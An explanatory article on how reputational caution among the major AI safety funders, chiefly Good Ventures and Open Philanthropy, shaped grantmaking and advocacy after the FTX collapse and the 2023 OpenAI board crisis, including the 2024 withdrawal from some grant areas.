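# Reputational caution among AI safety funders and its effect on advocacy

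## The funders, the advocacy groups and the events of 2022 and 2023

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Outside the AI companies, nonprofits that depend on grants do much of the work. Many of the field's first workers and donors came from two overlapping communities, effective altruism (EA) and rationalism. Effective altruists try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Rationalists, whose community grew up around the website LessWrong, value judging an idea separately from its associations.

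Reputational caution means declining or limiting a grant because association with the grantee may harm the donor or the cause. Every donor practises it to some degree. It became contested in AI safety because very few donors funded most of the field, and because two public crises, in November 2022 and November 2023, damaged the reputation of the movement those donors came from.

### Who paid

The largest donor was Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune co-founding Facebook and the software company Asana. The foundation has no full-time staff and relies on outside advisers, chiefly Open Philanthropy, which investigates and recommends grants. Good Ventures says that in 2023 it funded $575 million of grants that Open Philanthropy had recommended and about $4 million in its other areas of interest. Most of this money went to causes such as global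 health, scientific research and farm animal welfare.

Estimates of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding differ widely. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of grant databases last updated in January 2025, gives $46 million for 2023 and $63.6 million for 2024. It counts only work on the risks of advanced AI and leaves out topics such as fairness and privacy. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, and its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a much higher figure for 2024, $168 million in commitments across technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (bringing people into the field and training them). The wider categories probably explain much of the gap. The survey's figures are better for comparing funders because it used the same method for the others.

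The FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a second very large donor for most of 2022. It opened in late February, and by June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including $20 million for AI and $34 million for effective altruism itself (FTX Future Fund, 2022). It also gave more than a hundred outside "regrantors" their own budgets. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) reported that commitments had passed $210 million by 1 September. The fund had spoken of spending as much as $1 billion in its first year.

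Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which asks a changing group of recommenders to divide up his money. He also gives through other channels. *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* reports total grants of $44 million for that year, and *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025) reports $51 million for 2024.

Two smaller organizations complete the list. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes grants, typically about $25,000, to individuals and new projects. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give. Donors gave more than $60 million on its advice in 2025, over twice the 2024 total, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

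| Funder | Source of the money | AI safety grants, 2023 | AI safety grants, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Mostly Good Ventures | $46M | $63.6M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mainly Jaan Tallinn | About $30M | $13.2M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Individual donors, Open Philanthropy, other institutions | About $4.3M | $4M |
| Longview Philanthropy | The donors it advises, plus its own funds | No comparable figure | At most about $30M, on a different count |
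| FTX Future Fund | FTX | Closed (about $32M from February to August 2022) | Closed |

The *Overview* estimates that AI safety funding in 2024 totalled $111.2 million, including money from the US government and AI companies. Open Philanthropy provided 57 per cent of this total, and about 72 per cent of what remains when the government and industry programmes are excluded. Benjamin Todd, who had served as a recommender for SFF, gave a compatible estimate in December 2024 in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*. He estimated that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, and that groups it supported often got 80 per cent of their budgets from it.

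Even these shares understate the dependence, because the big donors also supported the smaller funders. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45 per cent of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, according to the fund's *April 2023* (2023) grant report. The FTX Future Fund gave Longview $15 million to pass on to others. Good Ventures' *Longview Philanthropy — General Support (October 2024)* records a further $15.96 million for Longview's running costs. A nonprofit that lost favour with the largest donor therefore had few other funders to approach, and some of those depended partly on the same donor's money.

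### How a grant reached Good Ventures

Open Philanthropy investigated grants and Good Ventures decided whether to make them, but outsiders routinely treated the two as one body. The fullest public account of the procedure dates from 2016, when Helen Toner managed it. Toner wrote in *Our Grantmaking So Far* that a grant began with a programme officer, a specialist who knew the people and groups in one field and chose which opportunities to pursue. The officer briefly looked into how much money the group wanted, its other sources of income, what the grant might achieve, and the grant's "potential risks or downsides". After getting rough answers, the officer asked colleagues for permission to express "strong interest" to the group. This early check was meant to spare applicants a long effort over a grant that Open Philanthropy would never make.

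The officer and applicant then settled the details, and the officer sought approval from senior programme staff or the leadership. From 2017, a "50/40/10 rule" set how much agreement this required. Senior staff had to understand and support at least half of an officer's grantmaking. Up to another 40 per cent could go to grants they could imagine supporting if they knew more. The last 10 per cent had to meet neither condition, but still went through some basic checks to stop grants that would create risks for Open Philanthropy. Officers therefore had a good deal of freedom, but a harmful association could count against a grant even in that last 10 per cent.

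After approving a grant, Open Philanthropy recommended it to another body, which paid. Its *Governance* page lists the usual payers as the Good Ventures Foundation, a separate Action Fund, and donor-advised funds, which are accounts that a public charity legally controls and the donor advises on. Before payment, staff checked the grantee's legal status. If the work involved lobbying, they also asked when and where a public filing would name the funder, a step that Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* still describes.

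Good Ventures had the final say over its own grants. In an early post, written while it was still part of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Open Philanthropy said that the foundation had the "final call." Good Ventures used that power in June 2024, when it withdrew from some grant areas and stated that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision.

Coefficient Giving tells grantees that over 99 per cent of recommended grants have ultimately been approved. The donor's preferences may still have mattered, because the figure excludes grants that were never recommended, and an officer who expects a refusal has little reason to recommend a grant. If caution stopped a grant, it most likely did so before anyone recommended it, and left no public trace.

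Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy were easy to confuse. Good Ventures had no staff of its own to speak for it. Tuna chaired both of Open Philanthropy's boards, Moskovitz sat on both, and the couple covered its operating costs. Open Philanthropy described the two organisations' grant databases as almost totally redundant, and its staff wrote that "Open Philanthropy made a grant" even when the money came from a donor-advised fund acting on their advice. But Open Philanthropy stayed legally separate because it planned to advise other donors one day, and by 2024 other donors supplied about 15 per cent of the money it raised or directed.

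That ambition was also the stated reason Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, after helping Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion. The announcement by Coefficient Giving (2025) focused on its plans to serve more funders, and Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* put the year's money from donors other than Good Ventures at over $200 million, more than double the year before. The old name had also caused confusion. Journalists had arrived at meetings believing the organisation was part of OpenAI, and some would-be grantees had mistaken it for George Soros's Open Society Foundations. In the same post, Coefficient Giving told EA readers that its relationship with the movement had not changed. The renaming is therefore poor evidence of a retreat from EA, though the timing could suggest one.

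### FTX and the OpenAI board

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a young billionaire and the most famous effective altruist. He said he made money in order to give it away, a career path that EA organisations had recommended. His fame had helped promote the movement, but after the bankruptcy his association with it quickly became a serious embarrassment. The story stayed in the news for the next year, and a New York jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy on 2 November 2023.

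The bankruptcy also removed a great deal of money, so some groups that lost funding in 2023 may have lost it because donors had less to give, not because donors were protecting their reputations. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* puts the loss at several hundred million dollars a year, relative to what people in the field had expected. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022 because less money was available. Under the new standard, it would have turned down 28 per cent of the grants it had made earlier that year. Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by half, for reasons unrelated to reputation, before recovering half of the loss.

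In the comments on Open Philanthropy's June 2024 post about the withdrawal, Moskovitz wrote that FTX's arrival had felt like the beginning of a plurality of donors, and that after it collapsed he became "quite fixated" on the lack of one. Good Ventures was again by far the most visible backer of the field, which made it the natural target for anyone with a complaint about a grantee.

The second crisis came a year later, on 17 November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving. Those directors included Helen Toner, who had once run Open Philanthropy's grant process, and Tasha McCauley, who also had ties to effective altruism. The board said it had dismissed Altman because he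 had not been candid with it, but many commentators and some investors blamed the movement and described the affair as an attempt by people with extreme fears about AI to wreck a successful company.

A link to EA suggested bad judgement about money and people after FTX collapsed, and after the OpenAI affair it also suggested membership of a faction that wanted control of the AI industry. The second charge mattered more in Washington, where AI safety groups were then trying to get policymakers to listen to them.

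### Advocacy, research and the tax code

Those groups did direct advocacy and policy research. Direct advocacy means trying to persuade lawmakers or officials to adopt a policy, and it includes lobbying for or against particular bills. Policy research produces analysis that officials may use or ignore. The Center for New American Security, a Washington think tank, is one of the research groups. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists it among the grantees that have studied technical approaches to AI security, such as enforcing rules through the chips on which AI systems run. The two kinds of work overlap. A researcher who briefs a Senate office on a published paper may influence a bill as much as a lobbyist does, and US tax law generally does not treat balanced analysis as lobbying, even when it reaches a conclusion about legislation.

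The law clearly distinguishes between types of organisation. A 501(c)(3), named after a section of the tax code, is an ordinary charity. Donors can deduct their gifts to it, but it may lobby only to a limited extent and may not support or oppose candidates for office. A 501(c)(4) is a "social welfare" organisation that may lobby without limit, but its donors get no deduction. Many causes have one of each. The Center for AI Safety, a 501(c)(3), does research and public education. It became widely known in 2023 for a statement, signed by many leading AI scientists, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside other global threats. Its 501(c)(4) sister, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, does the lobbying.

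In its review of 2023, Open Philanthropy proudly counted the Center among its grantees. By December 2024, as Todd noted, neither the Center nor the Action Fund was receiving money from Open Philanthropy, and SFF had just given them $1.1 million and $1.6 million respectively. Todd credited the two with some of the bigger successes in AI policy but did not explain why Open Philanthropy wasn't funding them. Reputational caution is one possible reason. Tax law limits what a private foundation may pay for, which might explain a refusal to fund the lobbying arm but not a refusal to fund the charity.

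### The causal claim

Critics of the large donors argue that worry about being associated with certain people and groups leads donors to make fewer grants or restrict them more tightly. Advocates then have less money and fewer staff, so they do less advocacy. As a result, they say, fewer lawmakers and officials hear the case for AI safety, and conservatives hear it least.

Any part of this can be false while the rest is true. A donor may decline a grant because they lack time or doubt that the work is good, and later mention reputation only in passing. Other donors may fill the gap. SFF planned to give between $5 million and $15 million in its 2024 round but gave over $19 million. Todd described this as a response to the gaps that Good Ventures had left, though he added that the money did not fill them all. Well-funded advocates may still fail. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Open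 Philanthropy, wrote in its review of 2024 that a better-organised lobby against AI safety regulation had emerged that year, and wondered whether safety advocates had caused some of the backlash.

Caution might even have helped advocacy. In policy work, who funds a group affects how people receive it, and Coefficient Giving has argued that right-of-center groups benefit from funders who are recognisably right-of-center. If that is correct, a conservative think tank that lost a grant from Good Ventures could gain credibility with Republicans, provided it found the money elsewhere.

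## How worry about association changes a grant decision

A donor who worries about association has to weigh the good a grant may do against harm that may come years later, either from something the grantee says or from someone else. Moskovitz described how he weighs the two in a long exchange in the comments on Open Philanthropy's June 2024 post about the Good Ventures withdrawal. He has since deleted his account, and his comments now appear as anonymous, as do some by other people. His are still identifiable because the writer speaks of Good Ventures' decisions as his own and other participants reply to him by name.

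### What a donor stands to lose

Moskovitz had no control over Sam Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, but he wrote that outsiders saw him as "just another 'adherent of SBF's worldview'". He could not have prevented this by choosing his own grants more carefully, only perhaps by keeping his distance from the whole movement.

Moskovitz's own giving also caused trouble. In 2019 Good Ventures made a grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. The grant paid for unrelated work, and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin. Even so, he wrote in the Good Ventures thread, the funders were "known (and largely reviled) locally in San Francisco" as Boudin's supporters. They published a statement to clear this up, which helped a little but did not change the story people told. A grant officer who studied the 2019 project could have correctly judged it harmless,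 because the trouble came from what the group later did outside that project.

Moskovitz also wrote of "anxiety about potential retribution from our national political work", which he called a stressful side hustle in that election year. He accepted this stress because he believed in the work, but he was less willing to accept it for causes he doubted. His example was insect welfare, which had nothing to do with political enemies or the press. After long thought, he remained unconvinced that money should go to insects instead of chickens, cows or pigs. The sums were small, but each such area took some of his energy, and the number of areas kept growing. He wrote that energy, attention and political influence are "more finite than capital".

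Political influence matters most for AI policy, and Politico showed in 2023 how a donor's name could threaten it. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* focused on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology experts working in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In 2022, Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became Horizon's first group of fellows. Politico counted more than a dozen AI fellows. The three senators leading work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

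The law allows nonprofits to pay for such fellows, and other groups also do. Politico based its case on Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest. Two AI researchers told Politico the network was drawing Congress's attention away from present harms, such as bias and misinformation, and towards licensing rules that would protect the leading companies.

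Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, answered that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. He said Horizon now operated independently, but did not answer when Politico asked how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and denied any financial motive. Moskovitz promised that all returns from Anthropic would go to philanthropy. In an awkward document from August 2022, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, but also that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect any particular worldview.

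*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* harmed Moskovitz as a donor, even though it does not establish that a fellow changed a bill to suit him. Senate offices, a House committee, RAND and Georgetown University's technology think tank all had to explain to a reporter why they had accepted help that his money paid for, and another office might well decline such help to avoid the question.

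People who followed the 2024 exchange still disagree over whether "reputation" is the right word for these concerns. Much of the disagreement goes back to a guess made in the Good Ventures thread by Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong. He guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna had strong opinions about things that hurt their public reputation, or that were "weird" in ways that might cause other problems. Habryka had a stake in the matter, since he understood that Lightcone could no longer get Good Ventures' money. Moskovitz agreed with the guess, then took it back when readers remembered only the part about reputation. He called "PR risk" an "unnecessarily narrow mental frame" and asked people to quote him instead of paraphrasing.

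Habryka returned to the subject in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast episode by Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton. His main claim was that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, which tightly restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. A LessWrong commenter on the episode objected that this summary left out the other costs in a way that made Moskovitz look bad. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had confirmed "the broad strokes" and disliked owning the implications. On the EA Forum, a reader of *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, who admitted to knowing little of the background, thought both were missing the main motive. The reader believed that Moskovitz found some of what the rationalist community tolerates to be racist and did not want to fund it.

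Moskovitz's comments suggest that he worried about his reputation with some grants and objected to the funding itself with others. He hoped somebody else would fund research on whether AI systems could have moral standing, and said he regarded such minds as within the circle of moral concern, which suggests he did not think the work was wrong. But he also wrote that he did not want to discover he had paid to give a platform to "somebody I personally loathe". Keeping such a grant secret would spare him public embarrassment, but he would presumably still object because it would still be his money.

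### The decision rule

At its simplest, a donor who counts these costs funds a grant if its expected value minus its cost of association clears the bar:

V − C ≥ B

Here V is the good the donor expects from the grant, and C is the expected harm from association, which is roughly the chance of trouble multiplied by the harm it would do. B is the bar, the good that the same money would do in the next best grant. The formula simplifies what Moskovitz described, but it fits his remark that the cuts fell "somewhere in the intersection of low conviction + highest pain potential". Low conviction corresponds to a low V, and high pain potential to a high C.

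The formula also helps explain a pattern that puzzled one participant in the Good Ventures thread. This person pointed out that nearly all the bad press about effective altruism over the previous year concerned work that Good Ventures was going to keep funding, so the cuts looked badly chosen if the aim was to avoid bad press. Moskovitz agreed that plenty of negative attention would continue and said he belonged to the "less is less" school of PR. A donor can sensibly keep funding an area with a high C if V is higher still, and cut an area that has never been in the newspapers if he barely believes in it.

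It matters who bears C. If a scandal would make Congress less willing to listen to AI safety groups, even a donor who cared only about AI risk should subtract that harm. Stress and local unpopularity affect the donor personally. Habryka said that Moskovitz was entitled to protect himself and Tuna from these, but that doing so was not a good argument "on altruistic grounds". Personal harms can also affect the cause, since a worn-out donor may give less or choose grants less well. But Moskovitz did not claim that caution was always better for the world. He preferred to "leave potential value on the table", and no longer wanted responsibility for the rationalist community "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value).

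So far the rule assumes that the donor knows C, but in practice the officer who investigated the grant knows it better. Three invented grants show why this matters. Each costs the same amount, the donor would lose 50 points in a scandal over any of them, and the bar is 10 points.

| Invented grant | Expected value | Cost of association after investigation | Cost of association at first glance | Net value after investigation | Net value at first glance |
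|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University course on AI law | 12 | 0.5 (1% chance of scandal) | 0.5 (1%) | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Conference with a controversial past | 16 | 1 (2%) | 7.5 (15%) | 15 | 8.5 |
| Campaign group whose leader insults senators | 18 | 10 (20%) | 10 (20%) | 8 | 8 |

The conference once invited speakers who caused a public row, but new organisers have since taken over. A grant officer who has talked to them puts the chance of another scandal at 2 per cent, while someone who remembers only the row would put it at 15 per cent.

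If the donor asks for low-risk grants and relies on the officer's inquiries, both the course and the conference get money. If a grant must be obviously low-risk, so that a person who has not read the file would agree, only the course does. The campaign group fails either way. The stricter standard excludes the conference, which is the best of the three grants at 15 points after its real risk, and sends the money to the course, which is worth about 10.

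Habryka says that Open Philanthropy came to work under the stricter standard. As the episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* summarises his claim, a project had to be "obviously low reputational risk" because Open Philanthropy's staff communicated too little with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts called the episode "pretty one sided". Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read out at the end.

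Moskovitz's comments in the Good Ventures thread give the claim some support. He said he and his advisers first tried "to take a scalpel to the problem", which presumably meant removing troublesome grants one by one. This failed because he could not connect his first impressions of a grant with how it turned out. He also had no time to get to know everyone and did not "sufficiently trust OPs judgement either", so he turned to "broad strokes". In the invented case, a donor who distrusts the officer's 2 per cent has little choice but to use the 15. But Moskovitz was explaining why Good Ventures left whole areas. Of the sources here, only Habryka says that every remaining grant had to look safe at a glance.

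The stricter standard may be reasonable for the donor. Suppose explaining the conference to the donor, and later defending it, would take 6 points' worth of time and patience. The conference's net value would fall from 15 to 9, below the bar, even though the chance of scandal hasn't changed. Open Philanthropy described something close to this in its post, warning that staff would now need a stronger case for grants that might use Good Ventures' limited attention. Habryka predicted that staff would be unable to make a "non-trivial chunk" of their most valuable grants. Open Philanthropy's Alexander Berger agreed with "non-trivial" but called it a matter of judgement whether the change was "huge".

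After the November 2024 election, Habryka raised a further worry with Muehlhauser, who was writing as lukeprog, in *lukeprog's quick takes*. An adviser needs to stay on good terms with its main client, and repeated disagreements strain the relationship. Habryka therefore expected Open Philanthropy to become worse at judging the value of the grants that Good Ventures felt strongly about. If he is right, C biases the estimate of V, and an officer may sincerely report that a grant is weak when it is only unwelcome. Muehlhauser did not respond to this point, but said that his colleagues often disagreed about which grants to recommend, which at least suggests that they had not all adopted the same view.

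### Intermediaries, endowments and more donors

Giving through an intermediary may not protect a funder from blame for controversial grants. One participant in the Good Ventures thread proposed that Good Ventures give an independent organisation a large, unrestricted lump sum to distribute as it liked. If the organisation then funded something odd, Good Ventures could say that it had no control over the grant. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but his team politely told him that it was naive to expect critics to accept the excuse, and he came to agree. He said people would hold the couple "ultimately responsible for the grants downstream of our decisions", whoever chose them, and gave Boudin as an example.

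Horizon had become a separate legal entity and said that it made its own choices, but one critic thought the separation made matters worse. David Skaggs, a former congressman and longtime chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that using Horizon to pay the fellows suggested an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI firms. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, he compared it to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through an "ostensibly arm's-length foundation". A donor who gives through an intermediary may therefore be accused of concealment on top of the original complaint.

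Habryka also disliked layers meant to hide a connection, because they reduce trust. He wanted an endowment because its managers could decide without asking Moskovitz, which would give the field a truly separate funder even if Good Ventures still took some of the blame. Moskovitz was sympathetic and said he might come back to the idea after some years if he found no other way to get real plurality, but Habryka feared it was already too late.

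Moskovitz put more hope in new donors with their own fortunes. A grant that takes too much of one donor's attention may suit another who believes in it more and will share the work of "decision making, persuading, defending". He claimed only that spreading grants across funders reduces some of the risks "some of the time".

The collapse of FTX is a good reason to be modest about how much new donors reduce the reputational risk of association. They reduce it only to the extent that outsiders can tell donors apart. Suppose five donors each have an independent 5 per cent chance of a scandal in a given year. The chance that at least one of them has a scandal is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. If the public sees the five as a single movement, each is exposed to more scandals than a lone donor would be, though perhaps with a smaller share of the blame each time.

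Another participant in the Good Ventures thread doubted that the movement could have both more donors and better public relations. They argued that a single dominant donor can at least keep money away from projects likely to embarrass everyone, but that this power weakens as other donors arrive, who may also care less about the movement's reputation. They thought FTX had done harm well before its bankruptcy by quickly funding things that looked bad and were bad. Their current example was Lighthaven, an event venue that Lightcone runs. Open Philanthropy did not fund such things, perhaps because of how they looked, but journalists kept calling Lighthaven an effective altruist venue.

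This is a serious objection, and Moskovitz's experience with FTX supports it, but it depends on the dominant donor being able to tell which projects will do damage. Habryka thought Moskovitz had this backwards. He believed it was the strange projects, such as early work on decision theory and the far future, that had attracted other rich donors, among them Tallinn and the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb. If so, C was negative for some of the grants that looked worst, because association with them brought money in. Moskovitz found this counterintuitive. He had watched the movement grow less appealing to other funders as it took on more fringe areas, and he thought a different approach could have built a much larger coalition. Neither man quoted any of the donors he was describing, and both could be right, since a project that attracts a few unusual donors may still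 put off many others.

Habryka expected that if new donors gave through Open Philanthropy, the staff advising them would still be thinking about Moskovitz's reputation. He thought anyone bringing more than about $200 million would do better to hire some of those staff away into a separate organisation. Moskovitz replied that his power came from the lack of other funding, not from formal control, and offered to leave Open Philanthropy's board. Another participant thought Habryka was too pessimistic, because think tanks have often started with one funder and later built their own reputations.

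### Self-censorship among grantees

Grantees see who gets money and who stops getting it, but they have to guess at the donor's estimates of V, C and B. Moskovitz chose not to explain more because, he said, critics would use any further explanation as "additional attack surface area". He meant critics among effective altruists who wanted to debate every boundary, an attitude he described as "give an inch, fight a mile". A donor who expects each reason to start another argument will give fewer reasons, which leaves the people who depend on him less sure what is safe.

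When a group depends on one donor, even a small chance of losing that donor carries a large expected loss. Suppose a group has a budget of $2 million a year, 80 per cent of which comes from one donor, and its director thinks there is a 3 per cent chance that a blunt newspaper article would end the donor's support. The expected loss is 0.03 × $1.6 million, or $48,000. Few articles are worth that much to a small nonprofit, so the group stays quiet, even though the donor might have liked the article.

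The pressure grows if one disfavoured activity can lose a group the funding for all its other work. Habryka concluded in the Good Ventures thread, from an email he had received and what he had heard from others, that this was happening. He believed Good Ventures was "blacklisting various specific methods, associations or conclusions" and not simply choosing fewer priorities. Under such a policy, an organisation could not protect its main work by budgeting separately for a controversial sideline. Moskovitz defended the use of broad criteria as a practical necessity, but did not specify how far they extended.

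Moskovitz conceded that there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", which he had not intended and would try to reduce. He had just been discussing Open Philanthropy's staff, many of whom, he said, agreed with Habryka and wanted to keep working with him. He based the concession on Habryka's reading of "their feelings and beliefs", which he trusted more than his own because he did not work in the office. He was therefore accepting a critic's impression of the staff who recommend grants. His concession makes a similar effect on grantees more plausible, since they have more to lose, but it is not a report of one.

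There is even less direct evidence about grantees. Neither man named a group that had softened a statement or dropped a project for fear of Good Ventures. Habryka told Muehlhauser that public criticism of Good Ventures or Moskovitz could very much affect whether a grant went through, but he called this his "honest best guess". He accepted that Open Philanthropy itself was happy to work with people who criticised it.

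Muehlhauser's evidence on the other side also has problems. Posting as lukeprog, he listed Open Philanthropy staff and grantees who had publicly criticised the leading AI companies. He called the list a convenience sample, which a colleague had gathered from whatever examples came to hand. Habryka pointed out that it included journalists at Future Perfect, a section of Vox that Open Philanthropy had never funded, and Muehlhauser acknowledged the mistake. The remaining names do count against a general fear of speaking out, but they don't show whether people are willing to criticise whoever pays their salary.

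Mild language may also have causes other than worry about reputation. Muehlhauser read Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the rationalist community, as saying that effective altruists call the danger from superintelligence worrying but uncertain out of concern for "polite company". Muehlhauser thought the difference was instead about how confident a person can reasonably be about poorly understood technology. He has himself thought since 2010 that building superintelligence under anything like present conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone, and he added that people with Yudkowsky's view should argue it "loudly and repeatedly". Silence on the EA Forum is no better evidence of worry about reputation. One participant in the Good Ventures thread knew many people who avoided posting there, and blamed upset readers and downvotes.

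An anonymous survey of grantees could settle some of this, as could comparing what groups published before and after they came to depend on one donor. Clearer rules would help grantees sooner. In the discussion with Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog), one commenter argued that a funder this important should say openly which kinds of work it will not support, so that people could plan around the gap, for instance by taking a well-paid job and funding the work themselves. Muehlhauser replied that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy and that the boundaries were "somewhat fuzzy", and the commenter then asked which kinds he meant.

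## Good Ventures' 2024 withdrawal from some grant areas

Good Ventures had left grantees similarly uncertain in June 2024, when it announced that it was leaving several areas but did not list them.

### The announcement and its size

Good Ventures wrote that it would exit "a handful of sub-causes" within its broad focus areas, which include farm animal welfare. Together, these sub-causes made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 per cent of any one focus area. It would not close a whole programme, but by default it would not expand into new causes in the near term. It had already notified the grantees immediately affected and said the decision did not reflect the value of their work.

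Good Ventures said its leaders had taken on too much. It had expanded quickly over the previous couple of years as Tuna and Moskovitz worked towards a "spend-down" rate of giving, fast enough to use up their fortune eventually. Each new area took more of their time than they had planned. They now wanted fewer strategies, ones they felt "more bought in" to. They conceded that they were very likely passing up significant chances to do good, and hoped other donors would take some of them.

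Good Ventures also said that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision. Alexander Berger had written earlier that Tuna in particular wanted to be more involved, and that some decisions staff had recently made alone would now reflect the couple's views. One participant in the Good Ventures thread, who would not name sources, suspected that some of Open Philanthropy's leaders also wanted to leave these areas. Berger replied that Open Philanthropy was open to working in them if another funder would pay.

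Neither organisation gave the cuts in dollars, but "less than 5 per cent" sets an upper limit. Habryka later put Good Ventures' grants on Open Philanthropy's advice at about $600 million a year, which would make that limit $30 million. Good Ventures' own total for 2023, about $579 million, would make it $29 million. The true sum could be much smaller.

The 10 per cent limit is harder to convert into dollars because AI safety groups could lose money under two focus areas, each with its own limit. Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants came to $46 million in 2023 on the narrower count, and 10 per cent of that is $4.6 million. But Open Philanthropy filed its grants to Lightcone, the best-known group to lose money, under a separate focus area for building the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks.

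Both percentages also leave out work that Good Ventures never started funding, and they don't show how much a small field might lose. A few million dollars is a minor saving for Good Ventures but could be most of the money for shrimp welfare research. The exits also didn't necessarily reduce total giving. One commenter said the farm animal budget would stay the same, with money from the abandoned areas going to other farm animal work.

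### Which areas it left

Several readers asked for a list of the affected areas, partly so that other donors could see where their money was now needed. Open Philanthropy's post named only one, research on whether AI systems ("digital minds") might deserve moral concern. The post described this as a possible new focus area that staff had wanted to explore, so it was mainly an area Good Ventures declined to enter.

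A commenter gave a longer list that added wild animal welfare, gene editing, and all work on invertebrates, including farmed shrimp. Someone asked for the source, and the thread contains no answer. But the exit from the animal areas is well documented. Rethink Priorities, a research group that had relied on Good Ventures to fund much of its recent work in those areas, later reported it, and Moskovitz gave insect welfare as an example of work he no longer wanted to fund.

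Habryka described the exclusion of the rationalist community in *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024), an appeal for donations. He wrote that Good Ventures would accept no further recommendations to fund Lightcone. As he understood the rule, it excluded any project that did almost any amount of "rationality community building", even if there was a strong case for the rest of its work. He found the boundaries confusing and thought Open Philanthropy was still working them out. Moskovitz's comments confirm the general decision, since he wrote that he no longer wanted to be responsible for that community.

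| Area | Who reported it | How well attested |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | Open Philanthropy and Moskovitz | Very well, as an area Good Ventures declined to enter |
| Invertebrates and wild animals | Rethink Priorities; Moskovitz for insects | Well |
| Rationalist community building | Habryka and Moskovitz | Well for Lightcone, poorly for the exact boundary |
| "Macrostrategy", the study of humanity's long-term prospects | Open Philanthropy, in October 2025 | Indirectly, when Good Ventures agreed to reconsider some of it |
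| Gene editing | One commenter, unsure of its scope | Poorly |

Habryka also published a much longer list of groups that he believed could no longer get Open Philanthropy's support, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, and the Long-Term Future Fund. The list is weaker evidence about the withdrawal because he was guessing in several cases, and in at least one he cited a conflict of interest between a grantee and a member of Open Philanthropy's staff instead of the withdrawal.

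Good Ventures is known to have withdrawn mainly from research on animals and on AI minds, a discussion website and an event venue, rather than from political advocacy. The main exception is some right-of-center AI policy work, where Good Ventures' limits became public later. Counting the whole $29 million as money taken from AI safety advocates therefore greatly overstates their loss, although Lightcone did later help with public persuasion. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* lists work on the websites for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of AI development, and for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

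### Why Good Ventures left them

The official reason, "limited capacity," puzzled one participant in the Good Ventures thread, who asked why research on digital minds would take more of the leaders' time than technical work on AI safety. The participant thought the phrase sounded like a euphemism and asked why Good Ventures did not simply admit that it did not believe in some of these areas.

Habryka guessed that the couple did not think the work was valuable and that Open Philanthropy had no time to persuade them. Moskovitz rejected this, saying he generally believed that all the areas were valuable, at least in expectation. He briefly accepted Habryka's other guess, that the work was "weird" or bad for the couple's reputation, and added that it had the same effects on effective altruism as a whole. He wrote that research on digital minds makes people think AI safety is about machines becoming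 conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. He considered machine consciousness only one of many ways that AI could cause a catastrophe.

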